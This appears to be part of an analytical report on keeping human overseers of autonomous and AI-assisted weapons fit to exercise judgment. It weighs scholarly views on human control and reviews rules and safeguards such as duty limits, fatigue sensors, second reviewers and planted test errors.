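Miller (2025) wants weapons to be controlled by people who understand moral rules, because software can follow only physical stand-ins for those rules, such as shooting at people who carry weapons and wear a certain uniform when nobody else is close by. Control is a matter of degree. A weapon that adapts to its surroundings is less predictable, and so less controlled, but may still be acceptable if its warhead is small, its range is short and civilians left the area long ago.

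Miller would prohibit weapons that attack with nobody able to step in, but would allow some supervised ones under restrictive conditions. Responsibility for what these weapons do would be collective, shared by the politicians and commanders who deploy them despite known risks and the designers, manufacturers and operators who also knew of those risks. Miller considers it obligatory to design the roles and equipment of the people in control so that they can exercise moral judgment responsibly.

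An organisation has resources that a tired individual doesn't. People are poor judges of their own condition, but a supervisor can see an operator nodding off and send in a replacement. Analysts on the day shift can discover that the software keeps confusing two models of lorry, which the night shift might be slow to learn. Decisions can then respond to moral reasons even when one of the people involved no longer does.

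Several reviewers provide a strong check only if they examine the evidence independently. Suppose three reviewers each have a 70 per cent chance of catching a wrong recommendation. If all three do so independently, they all miss it 2.7 per cent of the time (0.3³). If the second and third read only the first's summary, which omits the crucial detail whenever the first misses it, all three miss the error 30 per cent of the time. The organisation chart would be the same in both cases. Sharing responsibility may make this worse, since each reviewer can assume that someone else has checked properly.

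An institution also has to act through somebody at the critical moment, and that person may not carry out its decision. At Tarnak Farm, the controller correctly told the pilot to hold fire, but the pilot declared self-defence and dropped a bomb anyway.

This is a problem for the line Miller draws. If a supervised weapon attacks unless someone stops it, and its supervisor has fallen asleep, nobody can step in, so until the supervisor wakes the weapon is in practice one that Miller would prohibit. Designing the supervisor's role well must include making sure the supervisor stays awake, so institutional control still depends on an individual's condition, though other people can influence that condition.

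### Replacing the tired soldier with a machine

The views so far concern how people can keep control. In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller ask whether a machine would do less harm. They complain that critics compare autonomous weapons with an ideal soldier, when real soldiers are often exhausted, frightened and overloaded. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire caused 24 per cent of American casualties. Later, in Afghanistan, American soldiers mistook the sickles of women and girls cutting grass for guns. They also took the group for men, because the women and girls were carrying the grass in their headscarves instead of wearing them. The soldiers killed one and injured four.

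A machine does not need sleep or fear being killed. It also does not expect to see guns because it carries one, a bias that psychologists have found in people. Heller adds that when Army Rangers and Navy SEALs went through a stressful combat simulation with little sleep, their mental performance fell more than it usually does from alcohol intoxication or sedating drugs. In another experiment, police officers under high anxiety made wrong decisions about whether to shoot almost twice as often as calm ones.

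Trabucco and Heller conclude that machines will eventually comply with the law better than soldiers in at least some situations. If so, they argue, a ban on autonomous weapons would mean accepting more deaths so that humans could do the killing.

In 2022 they acknowledged the main gap in their case, which was that nobody had systematically compared autonomous weapons with soldiers, and they described their own comparison as impressionistic. They proposed listing the mental tasks that each legal rule requires, measuring how well people and machines perform them now, and projecting how both might improve. For a parked lorry, the tasks would include judging whether it is a lorry or a tank, whether it is civilian or military, and whether it carries building supplies or ammunition. Laboratory scores on such tasks would still not show how well people or machines perform in combat, where the enemy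 is trying to deceive them.

Machines also make mistakes. Trabucco and Heller accept that software struggled to recognise objects in dense towns and to judge whether a civilian was taking part in the fighting. Software has improved greatly since they wrote, but even an accurate detector can be dangerous when few people are real targets. They cite a security scanner that identifies the type of weapon a person is carrying with nearly 95 per cent accuracy. Suppose a weapon's software correctly judged whether people were armed 95 per cent of the time, in a town where one person in 50 carried a gun. Among 1,000 people, it would flag 19 of the 20 who were armed and 49 of the 980 who were not, so about 72 per cent of the people it flagged would be unarmed.

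Their remedy for such cases is to let machines attack only unmistakable targets. That is sensible, but it complicates the comparison with soldiers, because a weapon that attacks only tanks never has to handle the cases soldiers get wrong. A lower error rate would then reflect an easier task.

Replacing an exhausted operator with a rested one might also save the lives that a machine would save. American drone crews were short of sleep largely because of staffing and shift schedules. Trabucco and Heller's argument is stronger where no rested operator is available, as in parts of Ukraine's front line, or where an attack comes too fast for any person to respond.

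### A tired overseer as a second check

A tired overseer may perform worse than the software and still be useful, as long as they catch some of its errors. The table uses the invented figures from earlier. The software recommends 200 strikes, 4 of them wrong. A rested overseer rejects 80 per cent of the wrong recommendations and 10 per cent of the right ones. A tired overseer rejects 55 and 15 per cent respectively, and one who barely looks rejects 5 per cent of both.

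| Overseer | Wrong strikes prevented | Right strikes blocked | Right strikes blocked for each wrong one prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rested | 3.2 | 19.6 | 6 |
| Tired | 2.2 | 29.4 | 13 |
| Barely looking | 0.2 | 9.8 | 49 |

Without any overseer, all four wrong strikes would go ahead. The tired overseer prevents about half of them but misses more than twice as many launchers as the rested overseer. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many people the launchers would kill, and on whether a rejected strike is lost or goes to somebody else for a second look. The overseer who barely looks does no better than cancelling one strike in 20 at random.

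The best argument for removing impaired people from the loop is that, as software improves, they block more correct strikes for each wrong one they prevent. If only one recommendation in 200 were wrong, the same tired overseer would block about 54 correct strikes for each wrong one prevented.

The figures rest on the assumption that the overseer can see something the software missed. An operator who watches the video and phones another analyst may do so, but one who sees only the software's label and confidence score has no basis for correcting it.

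The risk from an impaired overseer also depends on what the overseer has the power to do. Someone who can only veto the software's recommendations cannot add a wrong strike, however impaired, although a veto may leave friendly troops exposed. The crew of the USS Vincennes could also start an attack, and they shot down an airliner after ignoring information from the ship's combat system that it was climbing. Heller cites that case as a danger of human control. It is a good reason to limit stressed people's power to start attacks, but a weaker reason to remove their power to stop them.

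### The power to refuse

Shany and Shereshevsky would object even if the comparison favoured the machine. The laws of war permit soldiers to attack enemy fighters but do not require them to. George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War, described seeing an enemy run along a trench holding up his trousers. Orwell could legally have shot him but did not, partly because the man was "visibly a fellow-creature, similar to yourself".

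An autonomous weapon would have shot the man, or spared him only because somebody had written a rule about it. Shany and Shereshevsky argue that human dignity requires the outcome to remain open for both the attacker and the person under attack. They also fear that such weapons would always use all the force the law allows against every lawful target.

Heller replies that most modern killing happens at a distance. A bomber crew never sees its victims up close, and people on a drone operator's screen may be little more than moving smudges. Heller also argues that compassion can't prevent mistaken killings, which account for most civilian deaths in combat, and that soldiers feel anger as well as pity. The last point has less force against Shany and Shereshevsky than against other critics, since they base their argument on the ability to choose rather than on kindness.

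Exhaustion is a harder case for that argument than distance. Shany and Shereshevsky value a refusal even if it comes from "sheer whim". On that reading, an impaired overseer who rejects strikes erratically still prevents the outcome from being fixed in advance. But so would a weapon that spared one target in ten at random, and they can hardly want that. The refusal has to be somebody's choice, and an operator who approves by habit, or fails to approve because they have dozed off, isn't choosing in any useful sense.

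Some exhausted people keep the power to refuse, as the Norwegian students who held fire did. The American artillery teams lost it because they were too exhausted to know what they were aiming at, so they saw nothing to refuse. The power to refuse therefore depends heavily on noticing what the target is, and a stimulant that restored alertness might restore part of that power.

Shany and Shereshevsky also allow exceptions. Their objection could give way if autonomous weapons dramatically outperformed people and considerably reduced suffering, and it would be weaker if machines could imitate human restraint. Exhaustion makes the first exception easier to meet, because an exhausted overseer makes more mistakes and exercises less of the choice that the objection protects. Their argument still applies when the overseer is exhausted, but it has to be weighed against lives saved, and it weakens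 as the overseer comes closer to approving automatically.

The commander could refuse instead by not launching. That would still be a human choice, but about a mission rather than a person. A commander planning the night before could not have known about the trousers.

### Where the views conflict

Better evidence could settle some of these disagreements. If trials showed that a narrowly limited weapon made fewer errors than soldiers in the same situations, or that tired planners overlooked no more than rested ones, several objections would no longer hold. Other disagreements are about what control is for, and evidence alone will not settle them.

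The sharpest disagreement is over the arrangement in the invented case, where software recommends and a person approves. Wood thinks recommendations can lead people to hand over their will to a machine, until they are "meat-robots pressing buttons". On this view, a tired operator who defers to the label has less control than a rested commander who launches an unsupervised weapon within tight limits. Shany and Shereshevsky see an important difference for dignity between software that supports a decision and a weapon that attacks by itself, and they would keep a person at the point of attack.

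| View | What a tired overseer contributes | Whose condition matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Control in advance (Wood) | Little, if the limits are tight | Whoever sets the limits and launches |
| Certification (Heller) | Little, and possibly harm | Whoever approves the target and the weapon |
| Institutional control (Miller) | Something, if still able to judge and step in | The overseer, and those who design and supervise the role |
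| The power to refuse (Shany and Shereshevsky) | A chance that someone will decline a lawful strike | The overseer during the attack |

Control does not always require a capable person at the moment of attack. Planners can settle the difficult questions beforehand for a ship's gun that shoots at incoming missiles, and probably for an anti-tank weapon searching an empty area for an hour. The case for needing a capable person is much stronger with the lorry at ten past four, because nobody could have known the evening before which vehicle would appear or how close it would be to the village. A rested commander could have controlled the worst risk in advance by requiring a second opinion before any strike near houses, but whoever was awake would still have had to decide whether this lorry carried rockets.

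## Rules and safeguards for keeping overseers fit

Whoever is on duty at the time has to make some decisions, such as whether a particular lorry carries rockets. Armed forces can try to keep that person rested, detect when they are not, or arrange the work so that one person's lapse does less harm. The rules on autonomous weapons require very little of this.

### Training and present fitness

Directive 3000.09 has rules on training people to use autonomous weapons, but none on whether they are fit to use them at a given time. Someone who learned to use a weapon months ago may not be able to use it properly now. The directive makes the Under Secretary of Defense for Personnel and Readiness responsible for the training. The same official oversees military health, but has no duty under the directive to check operators' health or rest.

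The closest thing to a fitness rule is a requirement that people who authorise, direct or operate autonomous weapons do so with "appropriate care". A commander who puts an operator on a third consecutive shift arguably breaches it, but the requirement does not limit working hours or oblige anyone to check that operators are fit.

The Department of Defense directive requires new approval for a modified weapon if its software, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. A change from 8-hour to 12-hour shifts is not on that list, though it could affect how many errors operators catch as much as a software update would. The department also requires monitoring for changes in a weapon's "use" that could contribute to failures, and a strict reading could include longer shifts.

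The directive's testing rules offer a better opportunity to address operator fitness. Before a weapon enters service, senior officials must verify that its interface and training have been shown to let operators exercise judgment, and that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions. Without any change to the directive, testers could include operators working at 4 a.m. after 20 hours awake. If those operators approved wrong recommendations as readily as right ones, the officials would have good reason to refuse to approve the weapon.

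An earlier version of the directive (Department of Defense, 2017) stated that testing and training would "ensure" how weapons perform, while the current version requires "sufficient confidence". That would also be a reasonable standard for overseers, since nobody can guarantee that a person will stay alert.

The rewrite that President Trump ordered in June 2026 could add a fitness rule, but the order doesn't call for one. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives defence and intelligence officials 120 days to set up an AI curriculum, which is another training measure. It also calls for AI systems to be "controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor and correct a system. On a natural reading, a system would meet that definition even if its overseer were asleep.

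Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary of Defense that a rapid update might limit operators' ability to exercise judgment, and asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a new Pentagon policy requires suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, so a company may struggle to make rested operators a condition of sale.

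Two international texts on human oversight of AI set no standard for overseers' sleep, stress or medication. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a non-binding text that the United States launched in 2023, calls for training that helps people understand a system's limits and avoid automation bias. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires makers of a high-risk system to design it so that overseers can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and stop it. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes.

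Drafts from the Geneva talks have called for human judgment and control suited to the context, along with limits on targets, duration and area. Under the new mandate agreed at the review conference in November 2026, the experts will draft their instrument in 2027 and 2028. A clause requiring overseers to be fit to exercise judgment would fit easily beside those limits.

### How other fields check people before they work

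American airline rules limit how long a pilot may be on duty, based partly on the hour the duty starts. A pilot who reports late in the evening may work for less time than one who reports in the morning, so the limits account for the body clock as well as time awake. Pilots must also declare before each flight that they are fit.

American nuclear power plants combine random drug and alcohol tests with limits on working hours. Workers who report that they are too tired, or who look too tired to a colleague, are assessed. A manager can waive the hour limits only to protect the plant's safety or security, and only after a supervisor has assessed the worker face to face.

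The American programme for people who work with nuclear weapons is mainly meant to ensure that they are reliable. Officials review each person's health, medication, drinking and behaviour, and commanders can suspend someone whose condition changes. The armed forces also require at least two authorised people to be present whenever anyone is with a nuclear weapon.

Reliability screening would do little to identify the operator in the invented case, who may have an excellent record but has been awake for 20 hours. A declaration of fitness depends on self-assessment, which was only slightly better than guesswork in the experiment by Sundelin and colleagues. The power stations' waiver procedure is the most useful model because somebody has to look at the tired person before making an exception. Military aircrew also have protected rest before flying, but commanders of the short-staffed Reaper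 squadron routinely waived it.

Stopping work is also easier in these fields. An airline can cancel a flight and a power station can shut down a reactor, though they lose money by doing so. A unit under attack may have no safe way to stop.

### Duty limits and naps

Evidence from hospitals supports limits on working hours. Kayser and colleagues describe a study in which newly qualified doctors working about 85 hours a week had twice as many lapses of attention as those working about 65. Even 65 hours is a long week by the standards of most jobs, so a schedule doesn't have to be ideal to reduce lapses substantially.

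Limits on duty hours do not ensure that people sleep enough, as the American drone crews' short nights before work suggest. Recovery time also depends on the kind of sleep loss. In research that Kayser and colleagues review, one night's sleep restored performance after total deprivation, but people needed several nights to recover from a run of short ones. A rule that guarantees a rest period before each shift therefore suits someone who has just missed a night better than someone who has slept five hours a night for two weeks. To protect the second person, the rule would need to count sleep over the whole fortnight.

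Naps treat the cause of sleepiness instead of masking it, and in the 88-hour experiment by Doran and colleagues they kept people's reactions faster and much steadier than going without. They take up a modest amount of staff time. If four analysts share a 12-hour night shift and each naps for two hours in turn, the team loses 8 of its 48 working hours, and at least three people are always awake. People are often groggy just after waking, however, so the team should not ask them to approve a strike in their first few minutes back.

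### Rules on stimulants

The US Air Force's ground test for dextroamphetamine can reveal side effects such as palpitations. But if the pilot is rested when they take it, the test cannot show whether they will still check a label properly while on the drug after 20 hours awake.

A test dose would be more informative if the person took it after a sleepless night and then had to judge recommendations, some of them wrong. A poor result would be a strong reason to keep that person off the drug, but a good result wouldn't guarantee that later ones will be good too, since nobody has established that the same person responds equally well each time.

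Stimulants restore alertness more reliably than judgment, so a commander could add a second reviewer when an operator takes one, rather than assume the operator can carry on alone. But operators who lose authority by reporting a dose have a reason not to report it. The rule would work better if operators automatically got a second reviewer after a set number of hours awake, whether or not they had taken anything.

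### Predicting and measuring fatigue

Fatigue models estimate how alert a person will be from their recent sleep, the time they have been awake and the time of day. Planners can use them to compare shift patterns before anyone starts work, which sensors cannot do. But Kayser and colleagues warn that prediction is difficult without complete and accurate sleep records. People also differ greatly in how much sleep loss affects them, and a model built on averages would give them similar scores. Such models are therefore better for designing rosters than for deciding whether a particular operator is fit to approve a strike.

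Sensors measure the person directly. Kelley, Vogl and colleagues (2026), in *Physiological Monitoring Under Varied Conditions of Workload and Fatigue*, kept 11 US Army helicopter pilots awake for up to 34 hours, though one withdrew because of discomfort from fatigue. Sensors recorded the pilots' heartbeat, brain waves and eyes while they took attention and memory tests, did several cockpit-like tasks at once on a computer, and flew a simulator.

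Pupil size was the only measure that changed with fatigue in all five tasks used to compare the sensors. In the cockpit-like exercise, the pilots' pupils were 0.3 to 0.4 millimetres smaller after about 20 hours awake than earlier. Heart rate, which responded to fatigue in three of the five tasks, fell by about seven beats a minute between the sessions at 13 and 21 hours awake.

The result is consistent, but it is an average for ten people in a laboratory, so it doesn't show that a sensor could pick out one unfit operator. Kelley and colleagues leave open how large a change should trigger a response. They also adjusted and refitted the sensors during the study, which they say would not be possible in the field.

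A 0.3-millimetre change in pupil size is small compared with the effect of a brighter screen. Heavy workload, fear and amphetamine all tend to widen the pupils, so an exhausted operator who had taken dextroamphetamine and then come under mortar fire might look alert to a camera. Blinking is ambiguous too, because people blink more both when they are tired and when their work is easy. Kayser and colleagues expect combinations of measurements to predict performance better than any single one.

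Even a good sensor's alarms would be more reliable at hours when more overseers are unfit. Suppose a sensor flags 80 per cent of unfit overseers and 10 per cent of fit ones. If 5 of 100 overseers are unfit at noon, it flags 4 of them and about 10 fit people, so most alarms are false and commanders may learn to ignore them. If 40 are unfit at 4 a.m., it flags 32 of them and 6 fit people, so most alarms are right, but it still misses 8 unfit overseers.

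The response to an alarm matters as much as the alarm's accuracy. The Army wants the aircraft's automation to do more when the pilot's performance drops. That makes sense for holding a helicopter's height and speed, but in a weapon the same design would give the software more control over attacks just when its overseer was least able to check them. An alarm about an overseer should instead slow the recommendations down, bring in another person or block further approvals.

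### A second overseer

A second person can catch what a tired overseer misses, but the benefit depends on when each is tired. In an illustrative case, an overseer who is exhausted half the time misses 50 per cent of wrong recommendations when exhausted and 10 per cent when fresh, an average of 30 per cent. If two such overseers miss errors independently, both miss the same one 9 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3).

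Two people who work the same nights will usually be exhausted at the same time. If each misses half of all errors when exhausted and a tenth when fresh, the pair misses 25 per cent when both are exhausted (0.5 × 0.5) and 1 per cent when both are fresh (0.1 × 0.1). The average is 13 per cent if they spend half their time in each state. A commander who staggers their shifts so that one is always fresh while the other is exhausted cuts this to 5 per cent (0.5 × 0.1).

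| Arrangement | Wrong recommendations that get through |
|---|---|
| One overseer, exhausted half the time | 30% |
| Two overseers, exhausted at the same times | 13% |
| Two overseers, exhausted at unrelated times | 9% |
| Two overseers, never exhausted at the same time | 5% |

Staggering the shifts more than halves the errors that get through, without adding staff or sleep. Miss rates in the worst hours are also higher than the averages. At 4 a.m., two exhausted people would miss 25 per cent of errors, while one fresh person would miss 10 per cent. A commander with only one rested analyst might do better to let that person decide than to rely on two tired ones.

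All of these figures depend on both people looking at the evidence before learning what the other thinks. The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it.

A second overseer also blocks more strikes that should go ahead. If either can veto a strike, and each independently rejects 10 per cent of correct recommendations, together they reject 19 per cent. Of 196 correct recommendations, they would block about 37, compared with about 20 for one overseer. Staff could send disputed cases to a third person, but only when there is time.

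### Caps on recommendations

Critics at a September 2026 hearing in Washington warned that AI may choose military targets faster than people can authenticate them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Limiting how many recommendations each person receives would protect the time they need to check each one.

Such a cap effectively sets a minimum number of overseers. Suppose that a proper check takes ten minutes and that overseers should spend no more than half of an eight-hour shift on checks, to allow for breaks and difficult cases. Each could handle 24 recommendations a shift. Checking the 1,000 attacks reported on the first day of the Iran war would have required 42 overseers, or 84 if two people checked every target. The real need would be greater, because staff also have to check the recommendations they reject, but a force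 that can carry out 1,000 attacks in a day could probably provide a few hundred analysts.

Ukraine would find the same cap harder to meet. At 12,000 targets a week, it would need 100 analysts working five shifts each, and its army's front-line units are badly short of people. It might have to check fewer targets, or accept shorter checks for those far from civilians.

A workload cap can also be too low. In the study by Kelley and colleagues, pilots who had been awake for more than a day held their airspeed worse on the easier part of the flight than on the harder one, and the researchers saw some of them nodding off. The two parts involved different tasks, so workload may not explain the whole difference, but an exhausted overseer with almost nothing to do is unlikely to stay alert.

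### Planted errors

Airport X-ray machines in many countries insert pictures of guns or bombs into images of real bags to test whether the screeners notice. Targeting software could similarly insert wrong recommendations to test overseers, with a lock that prevents a launch if an overseer approves one of them.

If real errors come up once every seven shifts, planting two errors a shift would give overseers a regular reason to look for them. Overseers could also get prompt feedback on planted errors, which they often don't get on real strikes. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, payment and immediate feedback together roughly doubled the share of wrong chatbot answers that people rejected.

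Planted errors would be a slow way to find out whether a particular person is fit. Someone who catches 70 per cent of errors would still catch ten in a row about 3 per cent of the time, and someone who catches 95 per cent would do so about 60 per cent of the time. Ten planted errors are therefore enough to tell the two apart fairly well, but at two a shift that takes five shifts, which is too long to judge someone's fitness on a particular night. Commanders would learn faster about a whole unit. Twenty overseers would face 40 planted errors in a single night, enough to show whether the night shift was catching far fewer than the day shift.

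The main danger is that overseers come to treat odd-looking recommendations as tests. An overseer who thinks a strike is only a test may approve it without much thought, and the lock protects nobody if the recommendation was genuine. Units would have to make planted errors look like ordinary ones and treat every approval as real. No experiment appears to have tried planted errors with tired people checking military targets, though it would be a natural extension of the Berlin study.

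### Stopping by default

Requiring approval for each attack protects civilians from an overseer's lapses. Directive 3000.09 comes close to this in one situation. A weapon that can't complete an attack as its commander intended must either stop or ask the operator for more input. Those options are equally safe only if the operator is fit. Stopping works even if the operator is asleep, but an exhausted operator may approve a request for input by reflex.

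Some weapons can work either way. Tan writes that Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission themselves. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop", yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator decides whether each attack goes ahead. With such a weapon, a commander could let a rested crew supervise and require a tired crew to approve each attack.

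A supervised weapon could be designed to stop attacking unless its overseer regularly confirms that they are awake, much as many trains brake if the driver doesn't respond to a prompt. People can learn to press a button while half asleep, so the prompt should require an answer that depends on information on the screen, such as the distance from the target to the nearest house.

A weapon should generally stop when its crew is impaired, but missile defence is an exception. If a ship's gun stops because the crew has fallen asleep, an incoming missile can hit the ship. Missiles are also far less ambiguous targets than lorries, so it is safer to let the gun keep firing.

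### When nobody can take over

Most of these safeguards need a spare person, who may not be available in combat. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading an American Ranger platoon through a 27-hour firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan in August 2009. Twenty hours in, radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing, snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

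Ramos stresses that every source of information pointed the same way, so fatigue may have played no part. But the case shows why relief and second opinions are hardest to get when a unit most needs them. Nobody could easily have sent a rested leader up a ridge during a battle, and the men who confirmed the sighting had been in the same fight. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but opposes letting software make the decision.

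If a radio link works, a unit can pass the decision to a rested overseer elsewhere, provided this was arranged beforehand. Without a link, a commander can restrict what an unfit overseer may approve. The overseer could still approve attacks on rockets already in flight and on targets within the limits set before launch, but not on a lorry entering a village. Overseers should keep the power to stop an attack whatever their condition.

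Sometimes people would die because of that restriction. If the lorry does carry rockets that will kill eight people, an exhausted operator with a clear view may be right to approve the strike. The laws of war require commanders to take feasible precautions, and what is feasible depends on the circumstances. A commander has more excuse if an ambush keeps a crew awake for 30 hours than if the roster made that predictable. An attacker that chooses when a war starts has planned badly if it is short of rested overseers on the first night.

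Emergency exceptions also need a time limit. The Reaper squadron's waivers covered a months-long crew shortage, not a sudden attack. A military service could make each waiver expire after a few hours unless an officer outside the unit speaks to the overseer and renews it. It could also record every renewal, so that an investigator can later see how long the overseer had been awake and who allowed them to continue.
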